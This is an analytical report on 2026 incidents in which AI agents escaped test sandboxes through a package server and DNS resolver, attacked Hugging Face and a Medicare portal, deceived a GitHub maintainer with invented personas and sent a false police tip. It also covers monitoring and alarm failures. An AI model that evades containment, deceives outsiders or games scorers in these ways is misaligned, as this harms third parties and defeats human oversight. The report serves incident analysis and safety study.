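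### July 8 to 20: the attack that set off no alarm

OpenAI reports no alert about the agents during the next eleven days. By July 9, one agent had tried to reach the internet directly, been blocked by the firewall's outbound controls and found a way around them through Artifactory. The agent should never have attempted the direct connection, but OpenAI mentions no warning to staff when the firewall blocked it.

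Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and cut the agents off on July 13. It reported the attack to the police before it knew who was responsible, according to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026). On July 16 it announced publicly that an autonomous AI agent system had attacked it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data.

At that point somebody at OpenAI could have searched the company's test records for Hugging Face's name. OpenAI had some reason to do so, since it had discovered the takeover of its own package server less than two weeks earlier, and Hugging Face had described an attack from a "swarm of short-lived sandboxes". But the connection was easier to miss than it looks now, because many companies were running AI agents by then and the leaders who knew about the server had not known about the message board.

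OpenAI discovered its part in the Hugging Face attack while investigating an attack by agents on its own infrastructure. The company treats that activity as separate from the chain of events leading to Hugging Face. A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity by accounts associated with Artifactory at 12:03 UTC on July 19. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* noted that the agents read 956 stored secrets that day, including credentials from the monitoring tool, and had started doing so by 14:43. This time people made the right decision, but the agents had done a good deal of damage by the time responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert.

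On July 20, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials during its own investigation, and that OpenAI's server also appeared in its evidence. OpenAI learned that its models were involved nine days after the first theft of Hugging Face data.

### What the outside investigators found

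METR and Redwood Research, an organisation that studies how to control AI systems, sent three people to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents that looked for a way to cheat usually had a task that could not be solved in the permitted way, because the specified vulnerability could not be used to retrieve the hidden text.

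Within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the correct answers. They did not simply submit them, because they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and believed that a scorer would check how they had obtained each answer. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about this imagined scorer. OpenAI's first account, quoted in ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*, instead emphasised a search for secret information that the models could use to cheat. On either account, much of the attack was of no use to the agents.

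The investigators had strong evidence about the agents, although they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to analyse transcripts too long for people to read. They had very little evidence about OpenAI's staff, because they had agreed not to examine the company's safeguards or its own investigation. They saw only one transcript from before the server was rebuilt on July 6. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, though the investigators wrote that, except where they noted it, the company had removed nothing important to their conclusions. The available information about the decisions of May, June and July therefore comes from OpenAI or from employees who spoke anonymously to reporters.

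### Weaknesses that were there all along

Several of Reason's latent conditions made the incident possible, and most were visible before July.

The agents used a shared credential to gain administrator access on June 26. The credential probably also made their activity harder to trace, since agents from unrelated runs appeared on the server under a single identity. Removing it was necessary but didn't stop the agents from communicating. Within three days of the rebuild, they had a new message board, using only the limited access that anyone needs to install a package.

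The server was the more basic weakness. OpenAI kept the containers separate but connected them all to this one machine. The investigators understood that it was not designed to hide users' activity from one another. The server could also reach the internet. Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of the security company LangGuard AI, told The Stack that agents did not need this kind of access. In his view, a person or a separate agent should fetch the packages and put them somewhere the test machine can read from but not write to. He also mentioned hardware data diodes, which let information travel in only one direction.

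Keirstead's argument is persuasive for ExploitGym, which has a fixed set of tasks, so its organisers could have listed most of the necessary software in advance. This is harder to do for training because the tasks vary so much. He was less accurate about monitoring. Before OpenAI published its technical report, he said there appeared to be none apart from recordings of the models' output, but the alerts of June 27, July 5 and July 19 show that some network monitoring was working. On June 27, the weakness was in how people handled the alert.

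OpenAI could also have discovered the impossible tasks from its own results. Before the incident, there were 198 tasks out of 898 (22%) that none of its models had ever solved. These made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the message board. ExploitGym's creators estimate that an even larger share of the tasks, around 30% to 40%, cannot be solved with the intended vulnerability. OpenAI could have checked the 198 by hand, or given agents a way to report a broken task without losing marks. Anthropic's replays suggest that such reporting can work, at least with its own model. Deleting every unsolved task would be a poor remedy, since a test of maximum ability needs problems that earlier models could not solve.

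The last condition was organisational, as training researchers, on-call responders and incident leaders each saw part of the problem. OpenAI has since written that recognising this sort of behaviour can require expertise from several teams. It had an incident plan, but is now adding clearer rules on who must be told about misbehaving agents and who can stop a run. Information could get lost without anyone being careless. For instance, the late-May team may have reported what it saw to the people who trained the model without thinking of it as a security matter.

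### Earlier warnings to the company

*OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) reports that two employees emailed top executives months before July, worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. According to the employees, the company added no security measures. The reporters saw the messages, which makes this better evidence than recollection alone, although the employees remain anonymous.

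If the newspaper's account of the emails is right, employees had complained about a lack of monitoring, and executives had put the schedule first. OpenAI now says that if its current chain-of-thought monitors had been running in July, they would have paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. By the newspaper's account, executives chose to accept a risk, whereas the late-May team's observation may never have reached the right person. The schedule can't explain everything, though, because the model that did most of the damage was not intended for release, so no launch depended directly on its results.

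Other reports are harder to weigh. OODA Loop's *OpenAI hacking incident exposes mounting risks in AI arms race* quotes a Financial Times story in which people with knowledge of the matter said OpenAI had been warned that its training approach could lead to a breakaway hacking incident. They said that in earlier tests, models had escaped their environments and tried to do real damage. The quoted passage omits who gave the warning and when.

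The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* cites a Reuters account of notes an agent left in OpenAI's systems explaining how to get around internal restrictions. These notes may have been part of the message board that staff saw in May, rather than a separate warning. Reuters' sources also said OpenAI often runs several evaluations at once and employees sometimes struggle to keep up with the data. This would help explain why staff did not pursue an odd observation in one test, and it makes the decision to launch tens of thousands of agents on July 7 look less prudent.

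According to The Decoder, an employee told TIME that models had broken out of sandboxes before and that staff always tried to patch the holes. The July response closely fits that description. Staff who are used to escapes and repairs may come to see the next escape as another repair job. Psychologists and sociologists have studied why people discount warnings in this way.

### Was the danger clear only in hindsight?

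OpenAI published two accounts on August 26. The technical report concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) makes the same concession but uses "should have". The first wording leaves open the possibility that staff acted reasonably given what they knew, while the second comes close to admitting fault.

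Hindsight makes the clues look clearer than they were, because a timeline shows the relevant alert without the hundreds of unimportant ones that may have surrounded it. This is a fair defence of the people who missed the link with Hugging Face on July 17, and perhaps of the leaders who approved the restart on July 7 without knowing what others had seen. It is a weak defence of the advice on June 27, because the responders had already picked out this alert, investigated it and found that agents were using the server to move through the network. That finding was enough to show that the test was no longer sealed, even without knowledge of the later attack.

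OpenAI also stresses that it had tested the sandbox and that the agents got through by combining previously unknown flaws. That explains why the outbound controls failed on July 9, but not why the server was still connected. Agents had used it to reach the internet on May 26 and as a stepping stone by June 27. By July 9, OpenAI's staff had known for six weeks that agents could get out through this server, and anyone with the authority could have disconnected it without knowing about the new flaws.

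On July 21, OpenAI told the public that its tests ran in a "highly isolated environment". An internal team had seen disallowed internet access eight weeks earlier, so the phrase described how the environment was designed rather than how it had been working. The people who wrote the statement may not have known this, since even the incident leaders had missed much of the history.

The claim about the monitors needs a similar qualification. After the incident, OpenAI improved its monitors using what it had learned about the behaviour they were meant to catch, then checked them against the same incident, so they would be expected to do well. An earlier alert also helps only if the person who receives it stops the test. On June 27, two weeks before the attack, staff had a working alert and a correct diagnosis, but testing continued.

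### The escape of September 20

By late August, OpenAI had begun tightening its network controls and had told responders to pause serious cases they could not quickly dismiss as false alarms. Some research had resumed under the new rules, while other work was waiting for further upgrades. On September 20, an agent in a training run used a misconfigured DNS resolver, which looks up website names, to get past OpenAI's filtering and gain limited access to the live internet.

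The resolver and Artifactory were both supporting services that a supposedly isolated machine could contact, and in each case the agent used the service to get out. In August, OpenAI had already promised to isolate, restrict or replace such services, and had warned that agents might exploit a single misconfiguration in an otherwise well-configured system. The escape suggests that OpenAI had again resumed work before anyone had checked every service the agents could reach. It doesn't show that the finished design would fail, because the reforms were still under way.

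OpenAI responded better than it had in June. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reported that OpenAI stopped the affected run. By September 25, the company had also said it would pause other work in which its most capable models used tools. This response is encouraging, but it came two months after a public scandal, when everyone involved had reason to be alert, so it is weaker evidence of how an on-call engineer will respond to an ambiguous alarm after a year without incidents.

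## What happens when testers leave the internet on deliberately?

Some testers deliberately connect a model to the internet because the task needs the web or they want the test to resemble real use. At Irregular, by contrast, Anthropic blamed the open connection on a misunderstanding, and anyone who compared the settings with the plan could have found the fault. When the connection is authorised, the settings match the plan, so comparing them can't show whether the decision to connect was a mistake. That depends on how much access the task needs, what the model is likely to do with it, and who gets hurt if the testers have guessed wrong.

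### AISI's test of July 25 to 28

AISI's *Incident Report*, released on August 4, describes 122 runs with seven models, done to compare a new cyber range (a simulated network for hacking tests) with one AISI already used. Internet access was on and the developers' cyber safeguards were off, as was standard in AISI's hacking tests. Virtual machines separated the agents from AISI's other systems, and no agent tried to break out of them.

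In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions on the live internet that AISI had not approved. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (about one in five), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in their 44 runs. These rates are poor estimates of how often each model would do this again, because most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by one agent, and later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

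In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project on GitHub, a code-sharing platform. It invented several people to press the project's maintainer to approve the change, and when someone challenged it publicly, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A human maintainer refused the code. The agent also sent real people messages and files, some of which were harmful. AISI found no resulting damage but conceded that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

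AISI had no monitor built to watch the runs in real time. On the morning of July 28, three days after the unsanctioned activity began, its general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The evaluation team began reading the agent's activity within minutes, and AISI had ended every run within an hour of the alert. AISI responded much better than OpenAI had to its own alarm on June 27.

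But AISI was lucky to get an alert at all. The agent had used Tor to get around some of GitHub's restrictions, and ordinary web traffic might not have stood out. Because AISI had allowed contact with outside addresses, it also couldn't use the simplest alarm, one triggered by any such contact.

AISI says it gave the agents internet access because real attackers have it and because the agents needed to download tools. The second reason justifies access only to a few download sites. AISI already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, so its controls were loosest in the tests where it switched the filters off and told models to attack.

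AISI had judged this risk acceptable for earlier models, and admits that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". OpenAI had given it a reason to do so on July 21, when it disclosed the Hugging Face attack, four days before AISI's agents first went out of bounds. By July 24, Anthropic knew that Mythos 5 had reached real systems from Irregular's environment, but it did not publish this until July 30. AISI's account does not mention a warning from Anthropic.

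The agents' instructions were also weak. In a number of runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within its scope. This only partly explains the agents' behaviour, because some went outside the scope even when they had what they needed. Nobody had told the agents not to use the internet against outsiders or deceive people. AISI had not thought such instructions clearly necessary for models with safety training, so its decision to connect them to the internet rested partly on trust in the models it was testing.

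### Anthropic's tests on live websites

Ordinary web tasks can also go wrong. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, describes models exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms, bypassing tokens or fees that restricted access to data, and using link shorteners to evade limits on a web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than its hacking incidents and says they had minimal impact. Its earlier search of transcripts had not ruled out milder cases like these.

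Several of the errors were almost clerical. Search Engine Journal reports that a research model submitted a real government form instead of filling in a practice copy, after the copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, had instructions to stop before the final step of a form, but submitted it several times because it expected one more confirmation page.

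The same model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police at 11:27 p.m. on July 18. It was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near a street named on the page, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. The page contained no description of a suspect. Based on the transcript, Anthropic believes Claude was producing sample content and did not mean to deceive anyone.

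Anthropic's instructions told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but they did not rule out submitting forms. Unlike default deny, a list of forbidden actions lets the model do whatever the author forgot to mention. The pages were chosen at random, so nobody could have foreseen every form the model would meet. AISI's decision had been defensible for weaker models and went out of date, but Anthropic's test was badly designed from the start, because typing a made-up sentence into a public form takes no special ability.

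Anthropic discovered the tip 72 days later, on September 28, when it stopped the automated process behind it. It told the police on October 7. According to a department statement reported in CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*, the tip went to spam and never reached the unit that vets such information, and there was no sign of unauthorised access to police systems. The department still called the delay unacceptable. It also objected to an AI system presenting invented information as though it came from someone who knew about a killing. Anthropic gave this harm little attention when it assessed the impact as "minimal".

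Anthropic responded by cutting live internet access from all its internal evaluations. Previously, it had restricted access only for hacking tests and some others it considered high-risk. The new restriction will last until the company confirms that its security and monitoring reliably catch this sort of behaviour. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* adds that Anthropic dropped some public evaluations and moved others offline. The restriction does not cover employees' own use of Claude, although one of the reported cases happened when a researcher was using Mythos 5 for internal work.

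### The Medicare portal

In June, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. When the website blocked some of its requests, the agent found a way to run commands on the server without a password. It read parts of the server's internal files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

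The available evidence suggests that this agent was authorised to use the web, though this is not certain. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* describes the work as internet-based research and reports that the agent first visited the portal for routine statistics. In Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), OpenAI says that its models were trying to look up answers and "took actions we did not intend". The statement faults the agent's actions but not its internet access.

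But OpenAI's impossible spreadsheet task in May had also needed the web, and by June agents had already used the package server to get online without permission. So even though this task needed the web and the agent reached it, the agent may not have had permission. Authorised browsing is still the more likely explanation. It is also unclear from the public statements whether this was a test or a training run, since OpenAI found the case in a review that covered both.

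The break-in took place early on June 19 in Australia (June 18 in California). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in parliament, reports that OpenAI's security team had recorded it by August 12. On September 10, the company told Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, by emailing an address meant for security tip-offs from the public. Agency staff saw the message the next afternoon, confirmed the flaw on September 15 and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office learned of the breach on September 19.

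Nine days of the delay therefore arose inside the Australian government, and OpenAI was responsible for the 83 days before its email. For up to eight weeks of that time, the company did not know what its agent had done, and for at least four more weeks it knew but said nothing. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and that it had since learned to notify people even with partial information. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* also reports that he agreed the break-in might never have come to light without OpenAI's email.

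### What a live connection adds to a test

The main argument for connecting a hacking test to the internet is that a sealed test may understate the danger. A real attacker can look up documentation, download tools and study the people who work at a target. If a model does badly because it can't do these things, its developer may release it with safeguards that are too weak. This is a serious concern, but testers can supply much of what an attacker would download in advance. Exposing strangers to deception is hard to defend as a way to measure how well a model deceives people, but testers could recruit people who agree to take part.

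Other tests measure how well a model uses the web. To check whether a model can find current information or book an appointment on an unfamiliar site, a tester needs something that behaves like the internet. Developers compare their models on public web search benchmarks, which run on the live internet by default, so a company that disconnects its model may have to give up the comparison.

Realism also affects whether a test predicts how a model will behave after release. Models are getting better at noticing made-up data and staged obstacles, according to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, so a setting that seemed real to one generation may look artificial to the next. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' decisions in safety tests with those they made in similar situations in real use. All six did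 worse in the tests, the opposite of what one might expect if they suspected someone was checking. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for improved or worsened the results, depending on whether the stated purpose was correct.

This is good evidence that artificial tests can mislead, but weaker evidence for giving models live internet access. The experiment changed what the models believed about the purpose of the test, and a real connection may not change that belief. In Anthropic's hacking tests at Irregular, the models had real internet access but treated real companies as part of the exercise because their prompt had called everything a simulation. According to AISI's technical report, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, it is uncertain how far its model recognised that it was acting against real people.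 Testers can't easily tell what a model's behaviour predicts if they don't know what it believed. OpenAI also found that models with better test scores tended to do better in real use, so imperfect imitations can still help testers compare models.

A live internet connection can also make test results less reliable, because websites change between runs and agents can leave things online for later agents to find. When AISI's agents reused accounts from an earlier run, they were no longer taking the same test as the earlier agents.

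### The people outside the test

The GitHub maintainer, the Philadelphia police and Services Australia had not agreed to take part in an experiment. Nobody warned them, and they had no practical way of telling that they were dealing with a model under test. They also did some of the work for tests whose results went to the developers and AISI. The maintainer had to examine malicious code and resist pressure to accept it, and Australian staff spent days confirming a flaw and shut down a public service.

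The damage from connected testing was slight each time, but partly because a volunteer was careful and a false tip landed in spam. The testers had not arranged either safeguard and could not have known that it would work. Society does benefit from knowing what these models can do, but that is a better argument for connected testing by AISI, which tests models to inform the government, than by a company running a web benchmark to see how its product compares.

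### Between open and sealed

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) asks outside testers of models with reduced safeguards to start with no internet access. The test environment may contact only the service that runs the model, and someone must verify this before every evaluation. This is default deny with the shortest possible allow-list, or list of permitted addresses. The agent cannot look anything up online, so testers have to install its tools and reference material beforehand.

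A longer allow-list restores some realism and would have met AISI's need for downloads, but the addresses are hard to choose. GitHub is an obvious place to get hacking tools, and it is also where the agent approached the maintainer. Testers would have to allow downloads from such a site while blocking posts to it, or copy the tools to their own server. Either approach loses little realism when testers know what the agent will need, but much more when they are testing whether it can find something nobody predicted.

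An AI system can launch an attack even through internet access meant only for reading. The Medicare agent sent its instructions through a public reporting page. Anthropic had limited the length of web addresses in some of its tools to block similar attacks, but several Claude models used free link shorteners to get past the limit.

Recorded copies of websites keep outsiders out of the test, provided the model cannot reach the originals. Anthropic's research model could reach both a practice form and the real one, and it used the real one when the practice form was unavailable. OpenAI's store of saved pages avoids this by working offline. Copies suit questions with stable answers better than news, prices or bookings, because saved pages go out of date and an imitation form can only simulate a response. A model that requests a page nobody saved will get an error, which may reveal the test or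 make the task impossible. Testers using copies therefore need to check that each task can still be solved.

Live supervision keeps a test most realistic, because the model uses the real web until a person or an automated system stops it. For tests of unreleased models that need the internet, Anthropic now works with the outside tester to determine whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that leaves its scope. The risk falls mainly on people outside the test, because a single missed action reaches them. Supervision also depends on a sensible scope. A monitor enforcing Anthropic's original instructions, which did not forbid submitting forms, might have let the police tip through. When Anthropic tried its new blocking measures on the cases in its October report, they stopped every one. However, Anthropic already knew about those cases, and OpenAI's test of its improved monitors had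 the same weakness.

A live internet connection is harder to justify in hacking tests than in tests of web browsing, because testers direct the model to attack and usually remove the filters that would stop it. AISI still allows such connections but now requires someone to justify each one. It ran its later test of GPT-6.2 Astra offline.

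## Why do competent people let safeguards lapse?

AISI kept giving its agents internet access after they had become capable enough to misuse it, and OpenAI's on-call staff advised on June 27 that a leaking test could continue. Both groups were experts in their field. Research on spaceflight, aviation and hospitals describes several ways in which skilled people stop using a safeguard or fail to notice that it is gone. That research did not cover AI laboratories, and most of the evidence about the laboratories comes from accounts the companies wrote after something had gone wrong. Applying any of these explanations to a laboratory incident is therefore an inference, and several often fit the same incident.

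### Getting used to a bad sign

Normalisation of deviance is the gradual acceptance of a departure from a safety standard because nothing bad has yet followed. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber rings were supposed to seal. Engineers had first found gas damage to a ring in 1981, after the shuttle's second flight, although the design allowed for none. They investigated, decided that a safety margin remained, and kept flying. Worse damage appeared over the following years, and each safe return made it easier to accept. The night before Challenger's last launch, engineers at the rocket's manufacturer warned that the rings might not seal in the unusual cold.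 They could not prove it from the data they had, and managers overruled them.

In the archives, Vaughan found that people had mostly followed NASA's procedures and had recorded the damage as an acceptable risk at one formal review after another. She had expected to find managers who knowingly broke rules to protect the schedule. In Reason's terms, the people she studied made mistakes but committed few violations. Her evidence is unusually good because much of the paperwork dates from before the accident, so hindsight could not have influenced it. This is only one case, but the board that investigated the 2003 loss of the shuttle Columbia found that NASA had similarly come to accept insulating foam strikes on earlier flights.

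AISI's decision to keep its agents online is probably the closest match in AI testing. A stronger model changes the conditions much as the cold night did, so harmless runs with weaker models are poor evidence of safety. But NASA's engineers had seen the damage repeatedly, whereas AISI has described no such earlier warning, and its staff may simply have relied on an old judgement.

On Vaughan's account, trouble is likely wherever staff find a fault, see that it did no harm, and leave it in place. After the July incidents, Anthropic searched its recent internal tests and found various sandbox misconfigurations that models had used, none of which had compromised anything outside. The company says it is correcting them. If it put off fixing some of them because they had done no damage, it would be starting to repeat NASA's mistake with the O-rings.

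### Trusting the automatic safeguard

Laboratories rely on automated filters and monitors because people can't read every transcript. In their 2010 research review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that people watch an automated system too little when other work competes for their attention.

This conclusion rests partly on a flight simulation that Parasuraman ran in 1993 with Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh. In four half-hour sessions, 24 volunteers steered an aircraft and managed its fuel by hand while an automatic system watched the engine gauges and corrected faults. The volunteers were supposed to catch the faults it missed. For some volunteers the system's reliability stayed constant, and for others it switched between high and low every ten minutes. Volunteers caught about a third of the missed faults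 when reliability was constant and about four-fifths when it varied. When watching the gauges was their only task, they did very well with either system. The volunteers were not pilots, but the review reports that experts show the same complacency and that simple practice does not cure it.

Anthropic's longest known lapse involved an automatic safeguard, and it happened during the collection of human feedback, not during a test. From May 2025 until April 2026, the filters that stop Anthropic's models from helping anyone make biological weapons did not run on the platforms where outside contractors chat with the models and rate their answers, according to the company's Risk Report of August 14, 2026, quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. A setting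 meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the records of suspicious conversations, so nothing reached a reviewer. Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) and ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) give the same figures from the company's report.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search the stored conversations, and it flagged 1,197 as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and another 378 came from exercises in which people tried to provoke harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Even so, the company now thinks it more likely that it has similar faults it doesn't know about.

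Complacency explains this gap only in part. Anthropic's reviewers had nothing to look at, unlike the volunteers in the experiment, who had the gauges in front of them. But people were deliberately asking for dangerous material on those platforms, so eleven months without a flag was a clue that something was wrong. In its previous Risk Report, in February, Anthropic had not considered the platforms a source of risk, which may be why nobody checked.

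A smaller case resembles the experiment more closely. According to Zvi, Anthropic asked Claude to find new kinds of training data that would make a model misbehave, for a controlled safety study. Claude improved existing methods but would not invent new ones, and staff discovered this only three days later, when somebody read its notebook by hand. For a while, they had apparently assumed that Claude was doing what they had asked.

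Staff could come to rely in the same way on the monitors that laboratories have added since July. Anthropic tested new monitors, which read a model's reasoning after the event, on the records of its own hacking incidents. They caught every incident except the Mythos 5 case, which they missed because they accepted the model's claim that its surroundings were simulated. On Parasuraman and Manzey's account, staff are most likely to overlook a case like that when the monitor has behaved consistently for months and they are busy with other work.

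### Drift under pressure

The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen offered a broader explanation in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). He pictured everyday working practice as a point moving within a space bounded by bankruptcy, unbearable workload and accidents. Managers cut costs, which moves practice away from bankruptcy, and staff save effort, which moves it away from unbearable workload. Both pressures tend to move it towards an accident.

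People notice the first two edges every day, but they may not see the third until they cross it. Rasmussen thought this especially likely where several defences back one another up. If someone skips a check, nothing happens as long as another defence holds, so the shortcut appears safe. Whether it is safe depends on which shortcuts other people are taking, perhaps in another department or company. Eventually an ordinary variation in someone's work gets past all the weakened defences.

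Rasmussen drew on the histories of large accidents, including the capsizing of the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise off Zeebrugge in 1987. The people responsible for the ship's design, its loading, its timetable and the harbour had each made decisions that made sense for their own part of the work. His account is easy to apply to an accident that has already happened, which is its weakness. To test it, someone would have to measure how often staff completed their checks before an accident and see whether the rate fell as the pressure rose.

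Anthropic's account of its training is fairly close to what he described. Developers train models partly in practice environments, which are tasks where a scoring system rewards success. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing these environments faster than its systems could vet them. A person had to judge each one that the automated review flagged, and defects began to appear faster than staff could remove or repair them. Irregular's turnaround of two or three days would have put similar pressure on its engineers.

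But Anthropic also acted to counter the drift, as Rasmussen's account allows. In April it froze all changes to its production training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. It moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. In the same month, a Claude model reached the internet from one of Irregular's exercises. Anthropic concedes that the security effort missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". The company had strengthened safeguards in the areas its managers were watching. If drift works as Rasmussen thought, checks will weaken first in areas like third-party evaluations, where skipping them saves time and the people who set priorities can't see the result.

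### Too many alarms

When most alarms are false, people respond to fewer of them. Hospital staff call this alarm fatigue. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied the effect in *Cry Wolf* (1984). People who had been warned of an electric shock that never came reacted less to the next warning.

In 1995, James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton measured how people respond to unreliable alarms. They gave students a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms, telling them that 25%, 50% or 75% would be genuine. About nine in ten students answered roughly the same share of alarms as they expected to be genuine. This saves effort, but a student who answers a quarter of the alarms, without being able to tell which are genuine, misses three-quarters of the real ones. False alarms can be even more common outside the laboratory. Barbara Drew and colleagues (2014) examined 12,671 heart-rhythm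 alarms from the intensive care units of a San Francisco hospital and judged 88.8% of them false.

Anthropic has admitted to a failure of this general kind. Its automated monitors flagged defective training environments, but human reviewers dismissed some of the flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. A model can learn to cheat from a task that rewards cheating or can't be solved honestly, and Anthropic suspects that what it failed to catch contributed to the July incidents.

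Anthropic has not published how many correct flags reviewers dismissed or what share of all flags were false, so fatigue is only one possible cause. The reviewers may have found the cases hard to judge, or they may have been clearing a queue that was growing too fast. The second explanation would make this another example of drift. Anthropic's plan to make the monitors more precise suggests that false flags were common. The company is also tightening the criteria for dismissing flags, which will probably work better if the flags become more trustworthy at the same time.

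Filtering out false alarms before people review the alerts can also discard real cases. Zvi's account of the Risk Report describes how Anthropic monitors its own staff's use of AI agents. A second stage of automated review cuts false positives by a factor of about 185, and researchers then read around 50 cases a week by hand. But in two of the categories Anthropic measured, the second stage also threw out most of the true positives. Without that stage, researchers could face thousands of cases a week and miss real ones because they are tired.

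The research on alarms suggests that adding monitors could make things worse if each adds mostly false alarms to the same small team's queue. It explains the June 27 decision less well, because OpenAI's responders had taken that alarm seriously enough to trace it to its source.

### Leaving it to somebody else

People are slower to act when they believe others could act instead. John Darley and Bibb Latané, two American social psychologists, showed this in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968). They put each student in a separate room to talk with others over an intercom. One of the other speakers, actually a recording, then seemed to have a seizure. Before the seizure ended, 85% of the students who thought nobody else was listening went for help, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening. Darley and Latané called the cause diffusion of responsibility.

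Later studies have broadly confirmed the effect, but found it weaker when the danger is obvious. Faults in computer systems are seldom obvious, so the effect might be stronger in AI testing. But colleagues, unlike the students, can ask one another who is dealing with a problem.

Anthropic's repeated accidents with its models' private reasoning may be a case of this. Developers try not to reward or punish a model for what it writes in its chain of thought (CoT), because the model could learn to hide its real intentions, and people who read test transcripts would lose much of their best evidence. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes what went wrong. With Claude Opus 4, Anthropic seems not to have decided whether it wanted to avoid such training. A technical error then exposed a very small share of Opus 4.6's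 reasoning to the scoring system. Anthropic noticed, but a separate error later exposed the reasoning in around 8% of training episodes for Mythos Preview and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

Anthropic's August Risk Report, which Zvi quotes, put the share at 5.1% for Mythos Preview and estimated 2.7% for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company had previously believed it had removed almost every source of the leak, but then found more. It has traced the leak to several misconfigurations in the software behind its training environments.

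Redwood Research suggests that many groups were building training environments in parallel and that nobody was directly responsible for keeping the reasoning out of all of them. It calls this wild speculation, and it had no view inside the company. But the idea is more plausible given how little work it estimates a check would have taken. It thinks somebody who knew what to look for would probably have found the larger leak by inspecting 100 random samples of what the scoring system received. If 8% of episodes are affected, the chance that 100 random samples contain none of them is 0.92 to the power of 100, or about 1 in 4,000. The same inspection would have had at most about a 1% chance of catching the earlier leak, which affected fewer than 0.01% of episodes. The earlier leak's size is enough to explain why it was missed, but the larger one went on for a long time even though one person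 could have exposed it in a few hours.

Redwood Research also cautions against judging all of Anthropic's safety work by these accidents, because Anthropic did not rely heavily on readable reasoning when it argued that its models were safe. Its staff may have taken more care with work they considered more important, in which case the accidents resulted from a decision about priorities.

Diffusion of responsibility may also explain the unchecked connection at Irregular, since two companies were each in a position to test it. If so, adding a third company could make a check less likely, unless a named person is responsible for it.

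### Can care prevent accidents at all?

These explanations all suggest that an organisation could do better by changing how its people work, but the American sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that this would be enough. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, he argued that some systems will produce accidents however careful their operators are.

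Perrow called a system complex if its parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators can't easily see, and tightly coupled if one failure leads to the next too quickly for anyone to step in. At Three Mile Island, the operators thought a valve was closed because a light showed that the signal to close it had been sent, but it was stuck open. Perrow saw no good way to organise work on systems with both properties, because complexity requires people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tight coupling requires strict central procedures. Extra safety devices may not help either, because they add more parts that can interact.

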